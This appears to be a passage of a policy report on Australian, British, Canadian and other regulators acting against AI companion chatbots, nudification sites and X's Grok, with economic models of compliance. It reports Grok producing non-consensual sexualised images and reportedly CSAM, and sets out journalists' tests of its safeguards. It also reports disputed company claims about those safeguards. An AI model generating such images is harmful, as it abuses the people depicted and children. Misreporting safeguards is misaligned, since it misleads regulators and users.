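| Later change | Age checks; no chat for Australian under-18s | No free access in Australia | Left Australia on 1 October 2025 | New safety instruction; promised more age checks |

The percentages are shares of each company's AI models, not of conversations, so an unchecked model could be handling most of the traffic or hardly any. Nomi's gap looks serious because its proprietary model was among those on which it didn't check prompts for self-harm or pornography. Nomi gave users who repeatedly asked for CSAM a seven-day suspension. Neither Nomi nor Chai told eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities.

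eSafety did not test any of the companies' answers, and this matters for at least one finding. Chai said that when a user mentioned self-harm, a separate model replied with "resources and de-escalation", yet eSafety listed Chai among the services that didn't direct users to help. A few test conversations might have settled the point. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, has since called for stronger powers to examine AI systems independently, because company assurances don't show whether safeguards work, according to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

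The notices also did not cover the chatbots that most children use. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI companion or a general assistant, but only 8% had used a companion. Five percent had used Character.AI, and at most 1% had used each of the other three. Over half of the children who had used either kind had asked for advice about their health or a difficult situation, talked about their feelings, or used it in some other companion-like way. eSafety's prepared answer to questions about why ChatGPT and Grok received no notice was that it generally sends about four at a time because more would delay its reports. eSafety also considers how much Australians use a service and how much safety information the company already publishes.

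The later changes are poor evidence that the notices worked. Chub AI left Australia two weeks before eSafety sent its notice, although eSafety's press release lists the departure among changes "following the transparency notice process". eSafety had already been discussing child safety with the company, and those talks may have contributed to its departure. eSafety still sent the notice because Chub AI might have come back.

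Chai told eSafety that it offered no free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026. Australia's new codes on age-restricted material took effect the next day, so they are a more likely reason than a notice sent almost five months earlier. A paid subscription is a poor substitute for an age check, since a child may be able to use a parent's account. Nomi added a hidden instruction for its companions to reject CSAM and encouragement of self-harm. eSafety doesn't say whether this applied only in Australia or why Nomi added it.

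### Character.AI and its American lawsuits

Character.AI made the biggest change. In early 2026 it introduced age checks for Australian users and removed the chat function for those under 18. It had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia in June 2025, so a change there would also affect more children than a change at any other service.

But the company was already under heavy pressure in the United States. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. In September 2025, a month before eSafety's notice, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and several other companies to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and introduce age checks, citing news reports and questions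 from regulators.

Character.AI would probably have stopped Australian teenagers from chatting even without eSafety's notice. That announcement came 13 days after the notice, but the timing fits the American causes just as well, and the restriction also applied outside Australia. The company faced possible damages over children's deaths in the lawsuits, whereas under eSafety's notice it faced a penalty only for failing to answer questions.

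Australia may have had more influence on when and how Character.AI made the change there. The Australian measures came in early 2026, after the November deadline and shortly before or around when the new codes took effect. The codes' rules on age checks gave the company a reason specific to Australia to have working checks. eSafety can reasonably claim some credit for those checks, but little for the decision to end the chats.

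### An ignored letter and a 14-day deadline

The 2026 case against an Argentina-based nudification service is much better evidence of what eSafety's orders can do. By March the service was receiving nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia. Soon after the new codes took effect on 9 March, eSafety contacted the company about its safeguards and got no reply.

On 19 May eSafety ordered the company to comply with an online safety code within 14 days. The *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) lists two breaches: the company did not check people's ages before letting them generate pornography or before letting them view it. The notice includes no allegation that the company made sexual images of women without their consent, because the code doesn't cover that.

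The service and two associated ones then withdrew from Australia. Their landing pages stayed up, but with blurred content and no way to log in. According to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, the companies' representatives told the regulator that the services would stay offline until they had suitable age checks. eSafety announced the withdrawal on 26 June but didn't give its date. The regulator didn't need to seek a penalty or a delisting notice.

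All three conditions for crediting the rule hold here, although the explanation for the withdrawal comes from eSafety, not from a public statement by the company. The case also allows a useful comparison, because the same company ignored a letter that carried no penalty, then withdrew within weeks of a direction that could have led to a penalty.

In June eSafety issued a direction to another nudification service, which promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety then announced that the seven most widely used nudification services in Australia had either withdrawn or "taken measures to comply". The seven seem to be the three that had returned with age checks, the three that had just left, and the one that had promised to comply but had not yet done anything that users would notice.

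### The slower case against X and xAI

eSafety's letter to X on 8 January 2026 was at least its sixth about CSAM since August 2024. According to eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026), it told X that it had not found such material as readily accessible on any other mainstream service. X acknowledged the letter the same day. eSafety had asked for a full response by 16 January.

eSafety began investigating X in October 2025 because of the wider problem with CSAM on the platform. In January it opened a second investigation, into xAI, after reports that people had used Grok to make such material. Unlike Ofcom, eSafety could investigate the Grok service itself and not only what appeared on X.

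However, eSafety acknowledged in a briefing for Senate hearings in February that the codes and standards don't address the systemic abuse of adults' images, so it couldn't use either investigation to make xAI stop Grok from undressing women.

Neither investigation had a published result by early December 2026. The latest entry in eSafety's list of enforcement actions was from 6 November, and no entry named X or xAI. The UK-based nudification company withdrew its services about twelve weeks after its warning, and eSafety announced the Argentina-based company's withdrawal less than six weeks after its direction.

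The difference is partly that, as in Ofcom's cases, failings on a small site are easier to prove than failings in X's internal systems. X also contests eSafety's powers at nearly every stage. It has gone to court to argue that an industry code applies to it instead of the standard eSafety is using to investigate it. If X wins, eSafety may have to start again with a direction to comply before it can seek a penalty. X also challenged an earlier notice about Grok's safeguards against terrorist material, and a tribunal sent the decision back to eSafety.

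The case about X's answers to the February 2023 transparency notice took even longer. X refused to pay an initial fine of A$610,500, and eSafety sued in December 2023. The case was still running in April 2026, more than three years after the notice, and ended later that year with the A$650,000 penalty. Even the second step on eSafety's list can take years if a company litigates.

eSafety does take on large companies. It secured the undertaking from Roblox and has taken Telegram to court over terrorist material. But its quick successes with AI came from companies that could leave Australia at little cost, and they say little about how soon it could change a product like Grok.

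### Who is protected when a service leaves

A service's withdrawal from Australia makes it harder for a teenager there to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image on impulse. This helps because the cases in schools involved well-known sites that were free and easy to use. Withdrawal does much less to stop a determined user. Before Chub AI left, its site advised Australians who searched for some of its companions to use a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Australia's codes require companies to take reasonable steps against such workarounds, but a company that has left has little reason to put much effort into this.

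Withdrawal also protects only people whose abusers are in Australia. Someone abroad can still upload an Australian woman's photograph, and women and children in other countries are as exposed as before.

Some users move to another service. Australian traffic to the Argentina-based site rose sharply in the six months before eSafety's direction, a period that includes the withdrawal of the UK-based company's three sites. eSafety doesn't link the two, and the Grok scandal also gave nudification a lot of publicity in those months, so displacement is only one possible explanation. Still, one would expect this pattern if people had looked for a replacement. eSafety's later action against the next most popular services was sensible, since a replacement that is harder to find will probably attract fewer casual users.

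Withdrawal protects adult women better than compliance does, because the code deals only with children's access. When the three UK-based sites returned with age checks, eSafety could count them as complying, but the women whose photographs people uploaded lost the protection the withdrawal had given them. The same will happen if the Argentina-based company returns with age checks. According to Telecompaper, eSafety can now order the removal or blocking of nudification services under the Digital Duty of Care Act 2026, so this protection need no longer depend on the company's choice.

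The balance is different for companion chatbots because adults have lawful uses for them. Chub AI's departure cut off adults as well as children, and some may have moved to a companion with equally poor safeguards. Character.AI's approach is more precise if its age checks work, because it ends chats only for under-18s.

It isn't known whether fewer Australians have become victims. eSafety has mainly published counts of visits to the sites, which measure use rather than harm. It received 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in the first part of the 2025–26 financial year, up from 25 in the same period a year earlier. Most of the 2025–26 period came before the first withdrawal, so these figures can't show whether the withdrawals helped. The figures for 2026 would be more useful, although a rise in reports could also mean that more victims had heard of eSafety.

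## Penalties, delay and a company's reasons to comply

Some nudification services left Australia within weeks of an order from eSafety, while X spent more than two years in court over a fine of A$610,500. Economists explain such differences with a simple theory that a company obeys a rule when breaking it would cost more than obeying it. The theory explains the small sites' behaviour fairly well, but X's much less so.

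### Becker's expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker (1968) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. For someone indifferent to risk, an offence is worth *Y* − *pf* on average, where *Y* is the gain, *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the punishment, expressed in money. A 10% chance of a £50 million fine therefore deters such a person as much as a 50% chance of a £10 million fine.

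Investigations are expensive, whereas a fine only transfers money. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them extremely heavily. Online safety laws look a little like this, with huge maximum fines and few cases. But Schedule 13 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires each penalty to be proportionate to the failure, which limits how far Ofcom can increase one company's fine to make up for the companies it didn't catch. Ofcom's £50,000 fine on Itai Tech for lacking age checks was less than 0.3% of the £18 million maximum for a small company.

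If offenders like risk, raising the chance of conviction deters them more than raising the punishment by the same percentage. The reverse is true if they dislike risk. Judges commonly believed that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, but Becker pointed out that, in this model, they could be right only if offenders like risk.

### Shavell's four conditions

Becker's model concerns how hard to punish and doesn't address whether to wait for harm before acting. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether society should regulate a risky activity in advance or make people pay for the harm afterwards.

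Liability works better than rules set in advance when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because the company can choose its own precautions. xAI, for example, knew far more than Ofcom about how Grok responded to requests. But a regulator that sees many services may recognise a common danger that each company underestimates, which is a reason to set some rules in advance.

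Another factor is whether the company can pay for the harm it causes. A company with few assets can't lose more than those assets, so the threat of a larger bill doesn't make it more careful. This favours rules that apply before harm occurs, especially for small nudification sites.

The third factor is whether the company may escape legal action. Victims of AI-made intimate images may not know the images exist or which service made them, and many could not afford to sue a foreign company. This also favours rules set in advance, even for companies that could easily pay damages.

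The last is what each system costs to run. A regulator that supervises everyone spends money on companies that would never have caused harm. Shavell later argued in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that checking conduct only after harm is inherently cheaper. Ofcom expected its online safety work to cost close to £92 million in 2025–26, according to a House of Lords debate in Hansard (2025). Large companies will cover such costs through fees of about 0.02% to 0.03% of their qualifying worldwide revenue.

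A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows how inability to pay and the chance of escape combine. In slightly simplified notation, a company facing only liability chooses the amount *x* to spend on care that makes this total as small as possible:

*x* + *a*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *a*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on care, *q* is the chance that somebody sues after an accident, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the company's assets. The term min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A site that could cause £10 million of harm, but owns £1 million and has a 20% chance of being sued, will take only as much care as if the harm were £200,000.

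Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous. Shavell found that it is usually best to combine a modest minimum standard with liability, because liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the minimum. Liability adds nothing to regulation if companies are very unlikely to be sued or have very few assets.

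Shavell assumed that a company must meet the standard before it can operate. In Britain, though, a company can launch without the required risk assessment and hope that Ofcom doesn't ask for it. If Ofcom acts only after a scandal, a duty that applies in advance has the same weaknesses as liability, because the company may escape a penalty or be unable to pay it. Fines also go to the state, so the victims receive nothing from them.

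### Why an unclear standard matters

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) gave another reason to combine liability with regulation, which applies even when every victim sues and every company can pay. Under the negligence rule they considered, a company pays for harm only if a court finds that it took too little care, and it has to choose its precautions without knowing exactly how much care the court will demand.

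In an earlier version of the paper, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain that extra care benefits a company by making an accident less likely and by making a court less likely to blame the company if one happens. Companies tend to take too much care when the court's standard is fairly clear, because a little extra care then greatly reduces the chance of blame. They take too little when the standard is very unclear, because the same effort hardly changes that chance. They also take too little if they expect courts to be lenient or if extra care is very expensive. In these cases a minimum safety standard helps, and it should be set below the ideal level of care because liability will encourage companies to exceed it. Where companies are already too cautious, a minimum standard makes matters worse. In a comment on the paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) added a premise that completed the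 argument.

Their example of an unclear standard was genetic engineering, then a new technology, and generative AI is a good modern equivalent. Ofcom has not yet decided what a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of a tool like Grok's image editor should contain, so a company may reasonably doubt that a more careful assessment would protect it.

In the model, however, everybody knows the minimum standard and the regulator enforces it with certainty. A duty to assess risks "suitably" is too vague to serve as that standard. A requirement to check users' ages before showing them pornography comes much closer, which may help explain why regulators have had quicker results with age checks than with risk assessments.

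People also change their behaviour to avoid becoming victims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that combining advance rules with liability can be best when people can reduce their own exposure to a danger but money can't fully compensate them for the harm, as with death or serious injury. A woman who deletes her photographs from X because a stranger might use AI to undress her in them is in a somewhat similar position, and counts of generated images don't include her loss.

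### A formula for one safeguard

Suppose a company has to decide whether to add a safeguard now or wait until a regulator forces it to. The safeguard pays if:

*C* < *p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *L*

- *C* is what the safeguard costs until the regulator's decision, including lost revenue.
- *p* is the chance that the company will have to pay a fine if it goes without the safeguard.
- *F* is the fine it expects, which may be far below the legal maximum.
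- *t* is the number of years until it pays.
- *r* is the yearly rate at which the company discounts future money. At 10%, £110 next year is worth £100 today.
- *L* is the immediate loss it expects, such as the chance that a government blocks the service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok in January 2026, multiplied by the profit this would cost. It also covers lost advertisers, payment firms and app stores.

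The formula assumes that the safeguard removes both risks completely. If it only halves them, the right-hand side halves too.

The figures below are invented, though some are close to those in real cases. The platform's fine is similar to the €120 million the European Commission imposed on X after nearly two years. The platform's 20% chance of a fine could come from a 50% chance that a regulator pursues a case and a 40% chance that the case then succeeds and survives in court. The small site is a nudification service without age checks, and its "safeguard" is to block British users. Its fine is similar in size and timing to Itai Tech's.

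| | Large platform | Small nudification site |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safeguard per year | £18 million | £100,000 |
| Time until the fine (*t*) | 2 years | 6 months |
| Cost until then (*C*) | £36 million | £50,000 |
| Chance of a fine (*p*) | 20% | 80% |
| Expected fine (*F*) | £100 million | £50,000 |
| Discount rate (*r*) | 10% | 10% |
| Value today of the possible fine | £16.5 million | £38,000 |
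| Immediate losses (*L*) | £10 million | £60,000 |
| Total cost of going without | £26.5 million | £98,000 |
| Does the safeguard pay? | No | Yes |

The length of the delay has the largest effect on whether the safeguard is worthwhile for the company. If the regulator finishes in one year, the value of the possible fine rises by only £1.7 million, but the company saves just £18 million by waiting instead of £36 million. The safeguard is then worthwhile by a wide margin. Doubling the chance of a fine or its size also makes it worthwhile, but by a smaller margin, and doubling the immediate losses makes it barely worthwhile.

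This result depends on the safeguard having a running cost, such as subscriptions lost because Grok refuses popular requests. If the whole £36 million were the one-off cost of building a filter, the safeguard would still be too expensive even with a decision in one year, and the chance and size of the fine would matter more. A fine that grew with each day of the breach would remove much of the benefit of waiting.

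For the small site, immediate losses matter more than the fine. Even an owner who never intends to pay the fine does better by leaving Britain, because the £60,000 of expected losses exceeds the £50,000 earned by staying. The fine alone would not be enough to make the site leave. If the case took a year, however, the site would do slightly better by staying. Regulators that want small sites to leave should therefore work quickly and approach the search engines and payment firms those sites depend on, instead of concentrating on larger fines that the owners may never pay.

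### Whose revenue sets the maximum fine

A platform with £2 billion of qualifying revenue faces a maximum British fine of £200 million. The maximum could be several times higher if the platform belongs to a larger group whose revenue also counts. X shares a group with the AI laboratory xAI and the rocket company SpaceX, so its maximum fine depends partly on whether revenue from rocket launches is included.

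In Britain, when Ofcom penalises only the company that provides a service, revenue from outside the service's regulated parts doesn't count towards the penalty. Lord Leong, the minister in the Lords debate, explained that qualifying revenue is worldwide revenue from the regulated parts of a service. A company that can't separate that revenue from the rest must divide its revenue by a "just and reasonable" method. He was describing the fees that companies pay to Ofcom, but Schedule 13 applies the same definition to penalties.

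If Ofcom holds another company in the group jointly liable, the maximum penalty is based on the worldwide revenue of the whole group, including businesses unrelated to online services. If the rest of the platform's group earns £13 billion, the maximum rises from £200 million to £1.5 billion.

Schedule 15 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits which companies Ofcom can hold jointly liable with a provider. A sister company must have contributed to the failure, and Ofcom would have a strong argument that xAI did, since it built Grok. A parent company can be held liable even if it did not contribute, although it can avoid liability if a majority of votes is the only form of control it has under the Act. Ofcom can also hold an individual who controls the provider jointly liable, which could in principle include Musk.

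The group consists of the companies that belong to it when Ofcom issues its decision, not when the breach occurred. SpaceX's revenue could therefore count even if the company joined the group after the scandal. Normally a final fine can't exceed the one Ofcom proposed in its provisional notice, but this limit doesn't apply if Ofcom adds a parent company at the final stage. Ofcom must first let the parent respond.

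The EU's rule is shorter and less clear. Article 74 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, caps a fine at 6% of the provider's "total worldwide annual turnover" in the previous financial year. This covers all of the provider's business, not only regulated services. But the article doesn't mention corporate groups, so the cap depends on who the "provider" is, which X.AI Holdings is disputing in court. If the court accepts that the Commission could treat Musk and his companies as one provider, the Commission will have a good argument for counting SpaceX's turnover. If not, the maximum fine for Grok may depend on the turnover of X's own company.

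X opposed the British approach before it became law. Its Irish company, then called Twitter International, told Ofcom that including a parent's revenue could unfairly inflate penalties, especially if the parent had no British business. It also wanted Ofcom to use profit instead of revenue, because some services have high revenue and low profit.

A penalty limit based on profit would benefit many AI companies, because they lose money. In the Lords debate, Viscount Camrose asked whether a loss-making chatbot could have negative qualifying revenue, and the minister didn't answer. It couldn't, because revenue is measured before costs are subtracted. A free chatbot with little revenue of its own is a more realistic problem, because its provider would face a maximum penalty of £18 million unless Ofcom could also hold another company in the group liable.

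A higher maximum fine changes a company's decision only if the company expects the regulator to use it. Adding SpaceX's revenue would make very large fines possible, but Ofcom would still have to show that any fine was proportionate to what X had done.

### Why mild steps sometimes work

Regulators settle most cases without a fine. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite described a pyramid of enforcement. A regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion, moves up through warnings and penalties if the company resists, and returns to milder treatment if the company cooperates. The top level is a sanction that could end the business, such as losing its licence. Most cases stay near the bottom because companies believe the regulator can and will impose harsher sanctions if they resist.

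In the formula, a letter costs the company nothing but is a sign that *p* has risen. A letter was not enough to make the Argentina-based nudification company leave Australia, and it left only when a penalty was the next step.

The pyramid is much weaker against X, which knows that regulators are unlikely to get the whole network blocked and that a fine, the next sanction down, may take years. If Ofcom could switch off one AI feature during an investigation, it would have a severe measure that it could realistically use.

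Ayres and Braithwaite's approach also gives companies little reason to comply before they receive a letter from the regulator, because they can expect one before any penalty. Starting with a letter is reasonable when a company has failed to file a form, but not when its tool can make millions of sexualised images in eleven days.

### Where the formula fails

X's long court fight with eSafety is hard to explain as an attempt to save money, since its legal costs were probably high. X may expect many more disputes with regulators, in which case a victory in one would lower *p* in the others. Or its owner may welcome the conflict. Becker's *Y* allows for this because it includes "psychic" income, such as the enjoyment of defying regulators, as well as money. If the owner also enjoys risk, a greater chance of a fine will deter him more than a larger fine.

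A scandal may hurt a company's reputation and drive away advertisers, but it also brings attention, and Grok's output rose sharply after Musk joined in. For a company that sells AI to banks or hospitals, the same publicity would be mostly harmful. Two companies facing the same potential fines may therefore make opposite decisions about whether to comply.

App stores can remove a product within days without proving a breach of the law. But Apple and Google might be far more reluctant to remove X than they were to remove the video chat app OmeTV, because X has many more users and a powerful owner. Relative to company size, *L* may therefore be smallest for the companies that are hardest to fine.

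In the formula, a later fine costs a company less, but an open investigation can worry investors for as long as it lasts, particularly if nobody knows which companies' revenue will be used to calculate the fine. A company that needs to raise money may therefore prefer to settle quickly, though a company can wait if its investors trust the founder to win.

Political pressure can raise or lower *p*. Pressure from British MPs probably made a case against X more likely. The US Justice Department's attempt to support X in court has the opposite effect, and no government is likely to do the same for a nudification site. The companies that could pay the largest fines are therefore also the most able to reduce their chance of being fined.

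## What companies changed and whether the changes lasted

X and xAI announced their main changes to Grok on 14 January 2026, nine days after Ofcom first contacted X and long before any regulator could have fined them. The public @grok account soon posted far fewer sexualised pictures. Grok's app and website improved much less, and in September a child protection organisation found that users had still been able to generate CSAM with Grok.

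### The changes to Grok

Much of what outsiders know about the changes comes from the Canadian privacy commissioner's investigation of X and xAI under the country's private-sector privacy law. The commissioner's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) sets out what the companies say they did and when. The table combines their account with X's public announcements and the main events of the same days.

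| Date | Change | Versions of Grok covered | Legal and political events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2025 | X starts its "crisis protocol", and both companies begin searching for content that breaks their rules | No change to the tool itself | Public complaints |
| 8 January 2026 (public by 9 January) | xAI blocks requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and limits image generation to paying X users | Public @grok account | Ofcom had given X until 9 January to explain itself. On 8 January the Commission extended its order to keep documents, and eSafety wrote to X |
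| 14 January | X announces that nobody can edit real people into revealing clothing | @grok, according to X; all versions, according to xAI's later account | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and Ofcom had opened its case on 12 January |
| 14 January | X announces that it geoblocks new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes where they are illegal | @grok and the private Grok tab on X | As above |
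| 16 and 22 January | X gives its safety staff stricter guidelines on sexual content | No change to the tool itself | Canada opened its case on 15 January, and California sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| March | X updates its privacy assessment to cover Grok's newer image model | No change to the tool itself | A Dutch court ruled on Grok's images on 26 March |
| By June | xAI stops non-paying users from making images and videos in one part of the app and limits them in another | Standalone app and website | Canada's commissioner sent preliminary findings, then published the report on 11 June |

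The two measures of 14 January differ in scope. The bar on editing applies to existing photographs, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes it as worldwide. The geoblock applies to generating new pictures of real people. According to Storey in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*, X said it would apply the geoblock "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Storey adds that users might get around it with a virtual private network.

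It is unclear whether the standalone app changed that day. X's announcement covered only Grok on X. xAI later told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its protections against sexualised deepfakes to the app and website on 14 January. But PBS reported that week that the app was still generating explicit images, and The New York Times reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover the app or website. Either xAI's dates are wrong or the added protections worked badly.

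This gap matters because, according to the commissioner, X's "Edit Image" button sent users to Grok's own website, where they altered the photograph and could then post the result on X. If the button still worked this way after 14 January, X's announcement did not cover the site where its users edited pictures. The commissioner says the button was released on 23 or 24 December, while press reports say 29 December. By the commissioner's dates, Ofcom first contacted X nearly two weeks after the release.

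### Tests of the changes

heise online's *X fails to intervene* reports that users could still make sexual images of real people with Grok at noon on 3 January, a day after those responsible for it had promised to address the problem.

When AI Forensics looked again on 13 and 14 January, the share of the public @grok account's images that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from about 53% to below 10%. X did not announce its ban on editing until the 14th, so the drop probably came mostly from the measures xAI says it took on 8 January, although users may also have lost interest or asked for different things. If fewer people could use the tool after it was limited to paying users, the number of sexualised images fell by even more than their share.

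Some gaps remained in X's safeguards. The Washington Times (2026) noted on 15 January that multiple reports contradicted X's announcement. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* later called the safeguards "flimsy" because they stopped only the more obvious requests.

The app and website could still produce far more explicit images than @grok, according to AI Forensics. Measuring how often Grok refused requests requires sending it a known set of prompts, because an analysis of finished images doesn't capture refusals.

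Nine reporters did this for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, based in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and said in invented stories that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

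| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in mid-January, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had told it they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child, and Grok still produced the images.

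The late January results are a fairer test of X's changes, because the mid-January prompts began on the day of the announcement and new safeguards may take time to reach everyone. Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to Grok or from chance. With so few prompts, a gap of this size would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

Some of the failed attempts may not have been refusals. Grok didn't produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it returned an error, gave no answer or showed a different person, which could have resulted from either a safeguard or a technical fault.

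The test was also limited because Reuters did not run the same prompts before January, so it can't show whether Grok had become stricter in private use. The Independent's account doesn't specify which version of Grok the reporters used. The reporters never asked for full nudity or explicit sex, so the results don't cover the most serious images. They do show that two weeks after X's announcement, Grok often complied even when the reporters told it that the subject had not consented.

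X reported a smaller fall than AI Forensics measured. In March it told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not revealed the number it started from. Without that number, the reduction doesn't show how many violations remained. xAI provided no figures to show that its measures worked on the app and website.

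The later evidence is weaker but points to continuing problems. IBTimes UK reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge, though a site can host old images without making new ones. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok had enabled users to generate CSAM. A New York Times experiment found that X users were still sharing such material, including items that authorities had already flagged. Hutchinson doesn't report how many requests the Centre made or how often Grok complied, so the Centre's finding can't be compared with the January tests. It does show that the safeguards still failed at least sometimes, eight months after the changes.

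A proposed class action in California alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive outputs back into its training, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has tested this claim. Musk has denied being aware that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images", according to Robins-Early (2026), in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. If the allegation is true, better filters might not solve the problem, because they could block some requests while the model kept the ability to make the images.

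### Pressure from other authorities

French and Indian authorities also put pressure on X and xAI, alongside Ofcom, the Commission and eSafety. On 2 January, French authorities widened their investigation of X and India gave the company 72 hours to act, according to Pixel Envy's *Grok Is Being Used to Depict Horrific Violence Against Real Women*. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report from March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the deepfake controversy to inflate X's value.

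Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and the Philippines also blocked it. These governments could offer to restore access in return for changes. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's announcement, and Indonesia did so later.

Privacy regulators could examine the standalone app as well as X. Britain's Information Commissioner opened its investigation on 3 February.

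The Canadian commissioner started investigating on 15 January and concluded within five months that X and xAI needed express consent from the people in the pictures and had not obtained it. The companies argued that users were responsible because they chose what to ask for. The commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business.

The Canadian report also shows how little the companies had foreseen. X's privacy assessment covered the image model that Grok received in December 2024, but X didn't update the assessment for the newer model until March 2026. xAI did not assess the @grok account separately because it saw the account as just another way to reach existing functions. This overlooked the main difference, that @grok posted its pictures in public. xAI also considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk. These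 were privacy assessments, so they don't settle whether X met its separate duties under British or EU law, but they make it seem less likely that the companies assessed the same feature thoroughly elsewhere.

Canada's privacy commissioner, who has no power to issue orders, recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that its safeguards worked. They refused but agreed to quarterly reports and independent audits of the safeguards until they had fully resolved the problem (Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). If the audits include how often the tool refuses requests, they could provide the repeated measurements missing from the evidence so far.

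The US federal government did little at first, and on 19 January Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described its intervention as limited. The states were more active. California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent, and 35 state attorneys general had written to xAI by early February to ask how it would prevent such images.

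On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and any profits the companies made from breaking the law. Virginia argues that X's January statements about the new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because users could still make the sexualized images in the app. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

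Private lawsuits began in January with Ashley St. Clair's case against xAI. According to Techdirt, xAI itself sued a user in July over CSAM made with Grok, which fits Musk's position that users are responsible.

### What caused the changes

With so many authorities acting at once, the test for crediting a rule with a change gives mixed results.

| Change | Did it closely follow a legal step? | Did it apply only where the rule did? | Did the company give the law as its reason? |
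|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to paying users, 8 January | Yes, three days after Ofcom contacted X | No | Only partly |
| Bar on editing real people, 14 January | Yes, two days after Ofcom opened its case | No, X applied it worldwide | No |
| Geoblock, 14 January | Yes, as above | In principle, but X did not name the countries | Yes |
| Limits on non-paying users of the app, by June | Probably, around the time of Canada's preliminary findings | No sign of this | xAI described them in its reply to the commissioner |

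The geoblock is the clearest sign that law influenced X. If X had only wanted to calm public anger, it would have had little reason to make a restriction depend on whether a picture was legal in the user's country. Because the geoblock depends on whether the images are legal, it is better evidence for the effect of laws against intimate images than for the effect of the duty to assess risks. Online safety laws probably added to that effect in Britain and the EU, because they make platforms responsible for dealing with illegal images that users share.

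Blocking images only where they are illegal also leaves gaps. Britain's offence of creating such images took effect only on 6 February, after Reuters had finished its test, so Reuters' British results don't prove that the geoblock failed. A better test would send the same requests from several countries with different laws, which none of the tests described above did.

DW reports that xAI limited the tool to paying users to stop anonymous users from abusing it. This is a plausible safety reason, because a payment makes a user easier to identify. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the limit "simply made that generation profitable". Both explanations could be true, but neither gives a regulator's order as the main cause.

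xAI says it made its changes to @grok on 8 January, before Ofcom opened a formal case and before the Canadian and Californian actions, which would rule those out as causes. By then it had already heard from India and Ofcom and had received more than a week of bad publicity. Ofcom's deadline for a reply was the next day, so X could include the new restrictions in its response. Ofcom's letter is therefore a plausible cause of the timing, though X faced demands from several others that week.

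The changes of 14 January have even more possible causes. Users in Indonesia and Malaysia had already lost access to Grok, and on 14 January the British Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, called the tool "disgusting and shameful" in Parliament. Starmer then said X was acting to comply fully with British law, but this was his description of X's motives, and X's published statement does not mention Ofcom's investigation.

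Legal pressure as a whole very probably brought the changes forward, but the role of online safety regulators is much harder to isolate. The evidence that they influenced Grok is weaker than for the Argentina-based nudification service, which withdrew from one country after one regulator made a specific demand.

### Effects on other AI laboratories

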